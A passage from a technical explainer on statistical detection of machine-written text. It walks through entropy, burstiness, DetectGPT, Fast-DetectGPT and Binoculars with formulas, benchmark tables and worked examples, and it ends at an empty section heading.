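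Mitchell and colleagues used four of these statistics as baselines for DetectGPT. The table gives the AUROC of each, averaged over the study's five base models, which range from GPT-2 to GPT-NeoX. Each model scored its own text.

| Statistic | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Log-rank | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

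These models date from 2019 to 2022, and the unnoticed top-k setting probably made the likelihood and rank figures too high. The ordering is still informative. Log-rank did slightly better than log-likelihood, and plain rank did worse than both. Su and colleagues ran a similar comparison on seven models, including the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama. LRR scored higher than log-rank on news (0.86 against 0.84), Wikipedia paragraphs (0.89 against 0.81) and stories (0.96 against 0.95).

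### Why entropy pointed both ways

Average entropy is the entropy of the scoring model's prediction at each position, averaged over all positions. The writer's words affect it only by changing the model's predictions for later positions.

Gehrmann and colleagues expected machine text to have low entropy, because such text should be familiar to a scoring model, making its predictions confident. A 2008 study by Lavergne and colleagues had found the opposite, which Gehrmann and colleagues attributed to language models having improved since then. Mitchell and colleagues later found that machine text had higher entropy more often than not, so they reversed the test and treated high entropy as the sign of machine text. The entropy row above uses this reversed test. It does slightly better than guessing on news and Wikipedia text, but on stories, treating low entropy as the sign would have worked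 better, with an AUROC of 0.62.

Decoding settings explain much of the disagreement. Su and colleagues treated high entropy as the sign of machine text throughout and varied the sampling temperature. The AUROC was 0.52 at a temperature of 1, 0.38 at 0.7 and 0.26 at 0.5. Low temperatures limit the text's drift into contexts where the model's next-token predictions have high entropy. GLTR used samples generated at a temperature of 0.7 or with a top-k cut-off, while DetectGPT used samples generated at a temperature of 1.

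Instruction tuning probably lowers entropy, as a low temperature does. In *Training-free LLM-generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), treating high entropy as a sign of machine-written text scored 0.35 on text from GPT-4-Turbo, so treating low entropy as the sign would have scored 0.65. Whether high or low entropy indicates machine-written text therefore depends on the generating model and its settings, which the user of a detector seldom knows.

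A classifier can learn the sign from labelled examples instead. *LOG-AID* (Titze and Halvani, 2025) fed average surprise, entropy, log-rank and two comparisons between a pair of Falcon 7B models into a logistic regression. It was entered in a 2025 competition whose texts came from 29 models, mostly GPT models, and some of the texts were disguised to look human. Its mean over five metrics was 0.827, below the 0.856 of a baseline that used only word frequencies.

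Word counts had also beaten OpenAI's likelihood threshold in 2019, but they did poorly in Gehrmann and colleagues' own test, with an AUROC of 0.63 against 0.87 for a classifier that used GLTR's four rank groups. The test sources were absent from the training data. Word counts reflect the vocabulary of particular sources, so they probably benefit more than token ranks do when the training and test texts are alike.

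### Burstiness

An average discards the variation within a text. GPTZero, a detection service launched in January 2023, popularized this variation as a signal under the name "burstiness". Tian explains in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* that a person may occasionally write a machine-like sentence but their writing tends to vary, whereas a model's writing stays steady because it chooses every word by the same rule.

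*On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) defines burstiness as the standard deviation of the perplexities that a fine-tuned GPT-2 assigns to the sentences of a passage. If four sentences have perplexities of 20, 22, 19 and 23, the mean is 21 and the burstiness is 1.6. Perplexities of 8, 45, 12 and 19 have the same mean but a burstiness of 14.4, which points to a human writer. Perplexity is unreliable on single sentences, so some of the measured burstiness is noise.

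The signal did not last long. *Counter Turing Test CT^2* (2023) compared human text with the output of 15 models on the same topics and found that these statistics differed little between human text and text from GPT-3 and later models. GPTZero stopped using perplexity and burstiness in autumn 2023, when it moved to a deep-learning detector, according to its *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*

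### Lastde

Burstiness stays the same if the sentences change places. Other methods use the order of the scores as well. GPT-who, by Venkatraman and colleagues, includes the change in surprise from each token to the next among its features. Lastde, the detector that Xu and colleagues proposed, goes further and treats the log-probabilities as a time series, like a heart trace:

1. It makes five versions of the sequence: the original, and moving averages over two, three, four and five tokens.
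2. It slides a window of three values along each version and computes the cosine similarity between each window and the next. The similarity is 1 if the two windows have the same proportions, and it falls as the scores jump about.
3. It sorts the similarities of each version into narrow bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A steady sequence puts nearly all its similarities in a few bins and gets a low value.
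4. It divides the text's average log-likelihood by the standard deviation of the five entropies. Higher scores suggest a machine.

In the "heron" example, the log-probabilities were −0.69, −1.39, −2.30, −0.22 and −3.91. They form three windows, with a similarity of 0.62 between the first and second and 0.37 between the second and third. If all the log-probabilities were equal, both similarities would be 1, whether the words were likely or unlikely under the model.

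The last step is harder to interpret than the rest. The denominator measures how much the irregularity changes with smoothing, so it could be small even for a very irregular text if all five versions were equally irregular. Xu and colleagues justify their choices mainly by their results. The table shows their average AUROCs over 12 generating models, first with each model scoring its own text and then with GPT-J as a surrogate. The two columns differ slightly in their models and types of text.

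| Statistic | Generating model scores | GPT-J scores |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Log-rank | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Entropy (high = machine) | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| LRR | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Lastde | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Much of Lastde's advantage comes from text written by older base models. With GPT-J as the scoring model, Lastde reached an AUROC of 0.89 on GPT-2 text, compared with 0.66 for log-likelihood. On GPT-4-Turbo text, the scores were only 0.81 and 0.80.

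### Spectral detectors

Lastde also has three settings to tune. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted a statistic with none and proposed *SpecDetect*. It subtracts the average from the log-probabilities and applies a Fourier transform, which expresses the sequence as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It then adds up the squared magnitudes of the waves. A high total, called the energy, suggests a human writer. They also tried features that describe how fast the scores fluctuate, but human and machine texts overlapped too much on these.

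That failure makes sense in light of Parseval's identity, a standard result about Fourier transforms. For log-probabilities $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ with mean $\bar\ell$ and Fourier components $X_k$,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}|X_k|^2=n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2=n^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$$

SpecDetect adds up only half of the frequencies, but the other half mirrors them, so its score is about half of this quantity. The detector therefore measures the spread of the token scores, and shuffling them would hardly change the result. The identity also means that a text twice as long with the same variance gets four times the score, so a single threshold would make long texts look human. The benchmark experiments avoid this problem by pairing human and machine texts of similar length.

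Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, use the identity to explain why the method works. They divide the tokens at each position into a head, the most probable ones, and a tail, the rest. Let $\gamma_h$ and $\gamma_m$ be the shares of human and machine tokens that fall in the tail. If the log-probabilities within the head and within the tail behave alike for both kinds of writer, the difference in variance is

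$$\sigma_h^2-\sigma_m^2=(\gamma_h-\gamma_m)(\sigma_{\text{tail}}^2-\sigma_{\text{head}}^2)+\big[\gamma_h(1-\gamma_h)-\gamma_m(1-\gamma_m)\big](\mu_{\text{tail}}-\mu_{\text{head}})^2$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ with the subscripts "head" and "tail" are the means and variances of log-probability in those regions. Suppose head tokens average −1 with a variance of 1, and tail tokens average −6 with a variance of 2. A person who picks from the tail 15% of the time produces a variance of 4.34, and a model that does so 8% of the time produces 2.92. Nearly all of the difference comes from the distance between −1 and −6.

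The same tail tokens also lower the average log-likelihood, to −1.75 for the person's text and −1.40 for the model's. Spread and average therefore carry much of the same information. Luo and colleagues analysed the scores that a set of detectors, including likelihood-based, spectral and mixed ones, gave to stories. A single underlying component accounted for 84% of the variation.

Spread helps most in long, unbroken stretches of generated text. It is weak on 30-word texts, which may contain hardly any tail tokens. At temperatures above about 1.2, machine text can vary more than human text, which reverses the signal. In the 2025 tests, with GPT-J as the scoring model, SpecDetect scored 0.91 on GPT-2 text and log-likelihood scored 0.66. Both scored 0.98 on Claude 3 text, and on GPT-4-Turbo text SpecDetect scored 0.81 and log-likelihood 0.80.

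### Predictable subjects

All these statistics compare a text with a fixed standard, but some kinds of text are more predictable than others, whoever writes them. In an invented example, passages from chemistry textbooks have a perplexity of 12 when a person writes them and 9 when a model does, while poems have 60 and 35. The machine's text always has the lower perplexity within each kind, but a threshold of 20 labels all the chemistry machine-written and all the poetry human. Tian's rule of thumb, that a perplexity above 85 more likely than not means a human source, has the same problem. Measures of spread have it too, because a poem's unexpected words raise the variance as well as the average surprise.

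Gehrmann and colleagues' test on unseen sources fits this account. Their human texts were children's books, *New York Times* articles and scientific abstracts, and their machine texts came from GPT-2 and from a *Washington Post* system that wrote sports and election reports. They tested on every pair of one human and one machine source, each time training on the other four sources. Average probability had a mean AUROC of 0.71, with a spread of ±0.25 across pairs. The four rank groups scored higher and varied less, at 0.87 ± 0.07. Changes in both generator and subject contributed to the spread.

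Setting a separate threshold for each subject would not always be enough. When Su and colleagues used Llama-13B to score its own text, log-likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.84 on stories but 0.43 on Wikipedia paragraphs, where the human text was usually more probable. A detector needs an estimate of how probable a text on that subject should be, which later methods get by comparing the text with alternative wordings.

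## Comparing a text with alternative wordings: DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT

DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT compare a text's log-likelihood with a reference value taken from alternative wordings of the text. DetectGPT produces these wordings by rewriting parts of the passage, while Fast-DetectGPT uses other tokens at each position.

### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians have known the best possible test for a simplified version of the problem since 1933. Suppose a text $x$ comes either from a human source, which produces it with probability $P_Q(x)$, or from a machine source, which produces it with probability $P_M(x)$, and the examiner knows both probabilities. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best score is then the likelihood ratio

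$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

At any given false-positive rate, no other score catches a larger share of the machine texts.

The logarithm of the ratio is $\log P_M(x)-\log P_Q(x)$, and a plain log-likelihood detector uses only the first term. In an invented example, a poem has an average log-probability per token of −3.6 under the machine source and −4.0 under the human source, while a chemistry passage averages −2.4 and −2.2. Log-likelihood ranks the chemistry passage as more machine-like, but the ratio ranks the poem higher because only the poem is more probable under the machine source than under the human source.

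In practice, nobody knows how likely people are to write a particular paragraph. $P_M$ is also hard to calculate, because it must account for the temperature and any cut-off used to generate the text, and a detector usually has only the model's unadjusted probabilities.

Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, use the ratio to connect detection with a problem from privacy research. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Koike and colleagues prove that the same ratio is the best score for both tasks if the model gives each text a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. Real models don't do this, but when the researchers ranked 15 methods on both tasks, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.66. One of the attacks uses the same formula as DetectGPT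 and produces the same scores.

The proof also limits how accurate any detector can be. If human and machine texts are equally common, accuracy can exceed 50% by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P_Q\|P_M)/8}$. The divergence here is between distributions of whole texts, so it grows with their length. In the earlier three-token example, the first human source diverged from the model by about 0.05 per token, which limits accuracy on a single token to 58%. Beyond about 40 tokens, the formula no longer rules out perfect accuracy, so even a slight difference per token might be detectable in a long text.

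#### Why other wordings can replace the human source

Koike and colleagues divide the substitutes for $P_Q$ into two groups. One group uses an external reference, such as a second language model. The other, which includes DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT, uses the probabilities of alternative wordings. It isn't obvious why these probabilities should indicate how often people write the original wording.

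Suppose a sentence has four possible wordings and people use each a quarter of the time. A model gives the four wordings the same total probability as people do, but splits it into 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average of the model's four probabilities is 0.25, which is also the human probability of each wording. The likelihood ratio, the model's probability divided by the human one, is therefore 2.8 for the favoured wording and 0.4 for each of the others. Mitchell and colleagues compare this kind of preference for an arbitrary phrasing to an unintended watermark.

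The substitution depends on people having weaker preferences than the model. If people also used the first wording 70% of the time, the true ratio would be 1, but the average would still give 2.8. Both detectors also average logarithms instead of probabilities, so neither computes the ratio in the lemma, and the lemma's guarantee does not apply to them.

### How DetectGPT works

DetectGPT scores a passage in five steps:

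1. It removes randomly chosen two-word spans until the gaps cover 15% of the words.
2. T5, a model that fills gaps in text, writes new words for them.
3. It repeats the first two steps to produce up to 100 variants.
4. The scoring model computes the log-probability of the original and of every variant.
5. It subtracts the variants' mean from the original's log-probability and divides the result by the variants' standard deviation.

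With $\tilde\mu$ for the mean and $\tilde\sigma$ for the standard deviation, the score is

$$d(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}$$

Suppose a passage has a log-probability of −300 and its five rewritten variants have −312, −305, −318, −309 and −311. The variants' mean is −311 and their standard deviation is 4.7, so the passage's score is 2.3. A second passage has −340, and its variants have −343, −331, −338, −346 and −337. Their mean is −339 and their standard deviation is 5.8, so the score is −0.2. All five variants of the first passage are less probable than the original, while three of the second passage's five variants are more probable. Mitchell and colleagues expected the first pattern from machine text and the second from human text.

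Comparing a text with its variants helps when the subject is predictable, because the variants are about the same subject. Mitchell and colleagues found that a single threshold, slightly below 0.1 on the difference before division by $\tilde\sigma$, separated human text from GPT-Neo 2.7B text reasonably well in four kinds of writing. Dividing by $\tilde\sigma$ typically raised the AUROC by 0.02.

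The variants have to be plausible. DetectGPT performed poorly when Mitchell and colleagues filled the gaps with random words, which make any passage less probable, whoever wrote it. Accuracy improved with larger versions of T5 and with more variants, up to about 100.

### The score as a measure of curvature

Mitchell and colleagues interpret the score as the curvature of the log-probability around the text. For a function of one variable, curvature can be estimated by comparing the height at a point with the average height one equal step to either side. The average is lower than the starting height at the top of a hill and equal to it on a straight slope.

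A text can change in many directions. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, contains the curvature in all of them, and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, gives the total. Hutchinson's trace estimator approximates this total by averaging the curvature along random directions. Applied to a function $f$ with random steps $z$, it leads to

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_f(x)\;\approx\; f(x)-\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(x+z)\big]$$

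If $f$ is the log-probability and the steps are rewrites, the right-hand side is the numerator of DetectGPT's score. A high score means the text is near a local peak, where most small changes make it less probable.

This is an interpretation, not a strict derivation. Words do not form a continuous space, so Mitchell and colleagues imagine one in which nearby points have similar meanings. The formula also requires each step to be as likely as its opposite, but a gap-filling model probably replaces rare words with common ones more often than the reverse. Larger versions of T5 gave better results, which fits the interpretation, since a stronger model should stay closer to the original meaning.

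In DetectGPT, Mitchell and colleagues describe a peak as negative curvature, while Fast-DetectGPT calls it positive curvature. Both terms mean that the text is more probable than its alternatives.

### DetectGPT's results in 2023

In the main news experiment, Mitchell and colleagues gave each model the first 30 tokens of each of 500 articles from the XSum dataset and had it write the rest. The generating model also scored the text. For GPT-NeoX, a base model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for log-rank, the best of the earlier statistics, and 0.77 for log-likelihood.

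DetectGPT averaged 0.97 on news across all five base models, against 0.87 for log-rank. Its advantage was smaller on Wikipedia paragraphs (0.92 against 0.87) and smallest on stories (0.97 against 0.96).

The unnoticed default of $k=50$ applied to these texts. Another experiment in the same paper supports this, because DetectGPT's average on news barely changed, at 0.98, when Mitchell and colleagues deliberately set $k=40$.

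They also tested two models with 175 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 Jumbo, using 150 examples of each kind of text to limit the cost. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-3 first and Jurassic-2 second. RoBERTa-large is a classifier that OpenAI trained to recognise GPT-2 output.

| Detector | Medical answers | News | Stories | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.69 |
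| RoBERTa-large | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.82 |
| DetectGPT | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.83 |

DetectGPT matched the trained classifier on average, but did better on medical answers and worse on news. A further test on text from other models showed a similar pattern. The trained classifiers did well on English news but failed on German news, while DetectGPT's performance hardly changed with the language.

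### Where DetectGPT fails

Scoring 100 variants makes DetectGPT slow, and expensive if a company charges for access to the scoring model. Poor variants also make it less accurate. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that T5 represents medical writing poorly, which would explain the lower scores on medical answers. In long passages, T5 may make mistakes when it has to fill more than about 20 gaps at once.

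The method also did badly on text from chat models. Koike and colleagues tested it on RAID, a benchmark that covers eight kinds of text, with each model scoring its own output. Across the eight kinds, its AUROC averages 0.67 on MPT-30B-Chat and 0.89 on Llama-2-70B-Chat, while plain log-likelihood averages 0.99 on both. Their version replaced 30% of the words instead of 15% and used a smaller T5, which may have weakened it.

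Log-likelihood probably did so well there because the output had low entropy. Su and colleagues varied the temperature of machine text and found that log-likelihood and log-rank detected it almost perfectly at low temperatures, while DetectGPT's performance showed no clear trend. They concluded that rewriting is more useful for text generated at high temperatures. They also proposed a variant of DetectGPT, the normalised log-rank perturbation (NPR), which divides the average log-rank of the rewrites by that of the original. NPR's performance usually improved as the temperature fell.

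DetectGPT is also less accurate when it scores text with a surrogate model. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026), it averaged an AUROC of only 0.51 on text from six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. The paper's correction to the raw scores raised the average to 0.92, so the rewrites still contained information that the standard score did not use.

### How Fast-DetectGPT replaces the rewrites

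DetectGPT needs a lot of computation mainly because the scoring model has to process each variant of a passage from the beginning. If T5 changes the tenth word, the probability of every later word may change too. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by leaving the passage unchanged. At each position, it compares the actual token with other tokens that could have followed the same original words. A single run of the model gives the probabilities of all these alternatives.

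Let $p$ be the scoring model and $q$ the model that supplies the alternatives. The score has the same form as DetectGPT's:

$$d(x)=\frac{\sum_j \log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})-\tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}$$

Here $x_{<j}$ is the text before position $j$. The reference value and the variance are sums over positions, and at each position over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$\tilde\mu=\sum_j\tilde\mu_j,\qquad \tilde\mu_j=\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<j})\log p(v\mid x_{<j})$$

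$$\tilde\sigma^2=\sum_j\Big[\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<j})\log^2 p(v\mid x_{<j})-\tilde\mu_j^2\Big]$$

Bao and colleagues' standard version estimates these sums by drawing 10,000 alternatives at each position. Computing them exactly gives almost the same accuracy and is about 10% faster.

The same model can do both the sampling and the scoring. Then $-\tilde\mu_j$ is the model's entropy at position $j$, and the numerator of the score is the text's total log-likelihood plus the sum of these entropies, so each token contributes its expected surprise minus its actual surprise.

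#### A worked example

After "So long and thanks for", the toy model from the first section gives its four words probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The entropy is 1.21, and the standard deviation of the surprise is 0.53. If this were the only position, the scores would be:

| Actual word | Probability | Surprise | Fast-DetectGPT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| the | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.20 |
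| your | 0.15 | 1.90 | −1.29 |
| that | 0.08 | 2.53 | −2.48 |

A single position gives little evidence, but small differences add up over many positions. Suppose a text has 100 positions like this one and its tokens have an average surprise of 1.05, which is 0.16 below the entropy. The differences add up to 16.4. The variances add up to 27.9, whose square root is 5.3, so the score is 16.4 / 5.3, or 3.1. With 25 such positions the score would be 1.5, because it grows with the square root of the length.

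#### What human text and pure samples should score

If the scoring model generated the text by pure sampling, the expected surprise at each position equals the entropy. The differences between surprise and entropy then cancel on average, so the text should score about zero.

Human text should also score about zero under a base model if it resembles the training data. If the average surprise of human tokens were lower than the entropy, slightly lowering the model's temperature would improve its predictions, and if it were higher, slightly raising the temperature would. Training tends to remove such easy improvements, so average surprise and entropy end up about equal.

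Bao and colleagues found that human texts scored close to 0, as this reasoning predicts, but machine texts scored around 3. Pure samples from the scoring model could not average 3, so these results suggest the same hidden top-k setting was used. Without a cut-off, a base model's own output and human writing should both score about 0, so Fast-DetectGPT would barely be able to tell them apart.

Instruction-tuned models are different because they tend to be overconfident. Human tokens are then more surprising than the entropy suggests, so human text should score below zero. The tuned model's own pure samples should still score about zero, so the detector can work even without a cut-off.

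### Fast-DetectGPT's speed and white-box results

On an Nvidia A100 processor, DetectGPT took 79,113 seconds, or about 22 hours, to process the news texts for five generating models. Fast-DetectGPT was about 340 times faster, taking 233 seconds.

It was also more accurate. The next table gives AUROCs averaged over news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, with each model scoring its own output. The texts probably had the same hidden cut-off as those in the DetectGPT study.

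| Detector | GPT-2 | OPT-2.7B | GPT-Neo-2.7B | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| LRR | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| NPR | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Bao and colleagues describe the improvement over DetectGPT as "around 75%", meaning that the average distance from a perfect AUROC fell from 0.045 to 0.011.

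Entropy alone scored 0.50 in the same tests, no better than guessing, yet adding it to log-likelihood accounts for most of the gain. Log-likelihood varies a lot from token to token because some contexts make the next token much easier to predict than others. Entropy helps by removing part of that variation. In news articles written by ChatGPT, adding entropy reduced the standard deviation across tokens from 2.19 for log-likelihood alone to 1.63.

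The results were weaker on newer base models. For Llama 13B and Llama 2 13B, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.95 and 0.93 on news, and 0.87 and 0.88 on Wikipedia paragraphs. It still did far better than the alternatives on the Wikipedia text, where DetectGPT scored 0.52 and 0.55 and log-likelihood 0.51 and 0.50.

Fast-DetectGPT also did well on the chat models whose text DetectGPT had difficulty detecting. In Koike and colleagues' white-box tests, its average score over the eight kinds of text was above 0.99 for MPT-30B-Chat and just under 0.99 for Llama-2-70B-Chat. Log-likelihood did about as well, so the entropy correction had little room to improve detection on these models.

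### What the two methods need from a model

DetectGPT needs only a log-probability from the scoring model for each passage, but it must score the original and every variant. Fast-DetectGPT processes only the original passage, but needs the model's full probability distribution over possible next tokens at every position. When Mitchell and colleagues tested GPT-3, its interface could score a submitted text but did not return full distributions, so they could run DetectGPT with GPT-3 itself as the scoring model, whereas Bao and colleagues used smaller open models to score GPT-3's output. Bao and colleagues suggest that companies could calculate the Fast-DetectGPT score on their own servers and return only the score, at little extra cost.

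The performance of both methods depends on the scoring model. Replacing the generating model with a surrogate lowered the average AUROC over the five base models from 0.96 to 0.87 for DetectGPT and from 0.99 to 0.97 for Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT can also use one model to supply the alternatives and another to score them. When GPT-J supplied the alternatives and the generating model scored them, the average AUROC over three models rose from 0.993 to 0.995.

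#### Positions that carry little information

*On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) criticises both methods for treating all positions alike, which lets predictable boilerplate dilute the signal. The formula for Fast-DetectGPT supports this criticism. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. If the likely token appears, it adds only 0.05 to the numerator, but the position adds 0.21 to the variance, nearly as much as the 0.28 added by the far more open choice after "thanks for". Stock phrases therefore increase the denominator while adding little to the numerator.

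Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDetectGPT*, address a related weakness by learning from training data how to transform the log-probabilities before combining them. They report improvements of up to 37% over the previous best method and prove guarantees about the error rates, but their detector needs training examples. Xu and colleagues kept the Fast-DetectGPT procedure but applied it to the Lastde score. Their Lastde++ subtracts the average Lastde score of sampled alternatives from the text's own score, then divides by the standard deviation of the alternatives' scores.

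Newer systems still use Fast-DetectGPT as a component. *FIBER* (2026) combines evidence from several detectors, with Fast-DetectGPT's score as the main signal about the text as a whole.

### Luminol-AIDetect and shuffled text

*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) compares a text with a scrambled version of itself. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the text is a single sentence, and measures how much the perplexity changes. La Cava and Tagarelli expected shuffling to disrupt machine text more because they believe it has smoother transitions than human writing. The method computes perplexity with GPT-Neo 2.7B, whichever model wrote the text.

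On RAID, shuffling typically multiplied the perplexity of machine text by four to five, but raised that of human text by only 20–60% in most cases. Typical increases would be from 8 to 36 for machine text and from 25 to 35 for human text.

The detector summarises the two perplexities in up to five ways, including their sum, difference and ratio. For each summary value $z$, it uses curves fitted in advance to estimate how common that value is among machine texts, $f_M(z)$, and among human texts, $f_H(z)$. It then calculates

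$$\frac{f_M(z)}{f_M(z)+f_H(z)}$$

The method picks the more likely source for each summary, then labels the text with the source it picked most often. Each pick uses a likelihood ratio for a single number instead of a whole text. Researchers can estimate the distribution of one number from a modest set of examples, so the method needs no substitute for the human source.

However, the method needs labelled examples, so it is not zero-shot in the usual sense, although La Cava and Tagarelli call it that. They fitted the curves to human and GPT-3 text from RAID, separately for each kind of writing. To choose the right curves, a user therefore has to know whether a passage is, for example, news, a review or a recipe.

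La Cava and Tagarelli report that Luminol-AIDetect had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% on RAID and missed 3.1% of machine texts, compared with 1.7% and 4.4% for Fast-DetectGPT. They chose settings separately to minimise each kind of error, so a single version of Luminol-AIDetect may not achieve both rates. The 11 models that generated the texts were also old by 2026 standards, with GPT-4 among the most advanced.

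The four- or fivefold rise in perplexity is surprisingly large, because moving whole sentences leaves most words with the same immediate neighbours. It is unclear from the description of the method whether one-sentence paragraphs within a longer text have their words shuffled. If they do, part of the signal could come from how a text is divided into paragraphs, and a person who writes in one-sentence paragraphs might be mistaken for a machine.

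The curves for English news also worked fairly well in other languages. Across 18 languages, Luminol-AIDetect missed an average of 8.7% of news articles written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Fast-DetectGPT missed 58%. Luminol-AIDetect missed none in Arabic or Greek but 51% in Slovenian.

La Cava and Tagarelli argue that their method, Luminol-AIDetect, takes less computation than Fast-DetectGPT because it needs only the probabilities of the tokens in the text, while Fast-DetectGPT has to process the whole vocabulary at every position. They count two model runs for each method. But Fast-DetectGPT needs only one run when the same model scores the text and supplies the alternatives, while Luminol-AIDetect always needs two because it scores two versions of the text.

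## Comparing two predictions of the same text: Binoculars and related ratios

Fast-DetectGPT takes the log-likelihood of a text and subtracts the log-likelihood expected from the model's own predictions. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) divides instead of subtracting, and uses two closely related models. Later detectors use a base model and its instruction-tuned version to measure how much tuning raised a text's probability. Another method compares one model's ordinary predictions with its predictions at a lower temperature.

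### The capybara problem

A detector that does not know the prompt can mistake machine text for human text when the prompt is unusual. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and it wrote about a Dr. Capy Cosmos who studies black holes. Under a Falcon model, the paragraph had a log-perplexity (average surprise per token) of 2.20, well above the averages for both human and machine text in their data. A detector that looks for low perplexity would classify the paragraph as human. DetectGPT also misclassified it, with a score of 0.14, below its threshold of 0.17.

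Detectors are also less accurate without the prompt when the request is less unusual. In *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (2024), every zero-shot detector tested had an AUROC at least 0.1 higher when given the original prompt.

### How Binoculars works

Binoculars estimates how surprising a text on this subject ought to be, and divides the observed surprise by that estimate. The standard version uses the base model Falcon-7B and its tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct:

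1. Falcon-7B-Instruct scores the text, which gives the log-perplexity.
2. Falcon-7B predicts the next token at every position. The program calculates the average surprise that tokens drawn from these predictions would have under Falcon-7B-Instruct. The mean over all positions is the log cross-perplexity.
3. The program divides the log-perplexity by the log cross-perplexity. A low score suggests a machine.

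With $p$ for the tuned model and $b$ for the base model,

$$\log\text{PPL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

$$\log\text{X-PPL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\sum_v b(v\mid x_{<j})\log p(v\mid x_{<j})$$

$$B(x)=\frac{\log\text{PPL}}{\log\text{X-PPL}}$$

The models must share a tokeniser because the second formula pairs their probabilities token by token. These roles follow the paper's description of its experiments. The notation in its general formula for the ratio assigns them differently, which could mislead someone implementing the method.

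The denominator in Binoculars is the reference value that Fast-DetectGPT would use if Falcon-7B supplied the alternatives and Falcon-7B-Instruct scored them, except that Binoculars reverses the sign and divides by $n$.

#### A worked example

Suppose a story ends so far with "The capybara pointed its telescope at the", and only four words can come next. The probabilities in this example are invented.

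| Next word | Base model | Tuned model | Surprise under tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| stars | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| sky | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| moon | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| pond | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

Weighting the surprises by the base model's probabilities gives a log cross-perplexity of 1.32. If this were the whole text, "stars" would score 0.53 (0.69 / 1.32) and "moon" would score 1.44.

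For a longer text, Binoculars averages the numerator and the denominator separately before dividing. The next table gives invented averages for four whole texts.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report by a machine | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| Weather report by a person | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Capybara story by a machine | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.72 |
| Capybara story by a person | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |

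Any log-perplexity threshold that flags the machine-written capybara story also flags the human-written weather report, but a threshold of 0.9 on the ratio classifies all four texts correctly.

The correction helps only after the first appearance of "capybara", when the odd context makes the models less certain and so raises the expected surprise too. At the word itself, the surprise raises only the numerator, because both models made their predictions before seeing it. GPT-4's paragraph about Dr. Cosmos scored 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. That score is below Hans and colleagues' threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly labelled the paragraph machine-written.

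#### Why human text scores about 1

If the base model predicted human writing perfectly, human tokens would behave like draws from its predictions. Their average surprise under the tuned model would then equal the cross-perplexity term, and the ratio would be 1. Hans and colleagues did find an average of about 1 for human text. Text from a tuned model should score lower if that model and Falcon-7B-Instruct assign high probability to the same tokens.

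Their experiments partly support this account. They fine-tuned Falcon-7B on a set of instructions and, at several stages of this training, used it in place of Falcon-7B-Instruct. Detection improved almost steadily with training, though the original Falcon-7B-Instruct still did best. But two base models, Llama 13B and Llama 2 13B, also worked well on most of the test data, so tuning cannot be the whole explanation. Hans and colleagues' more general explanation is that two language models resemble each other more than either resembles a human writer.

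### The 2024 evaluation

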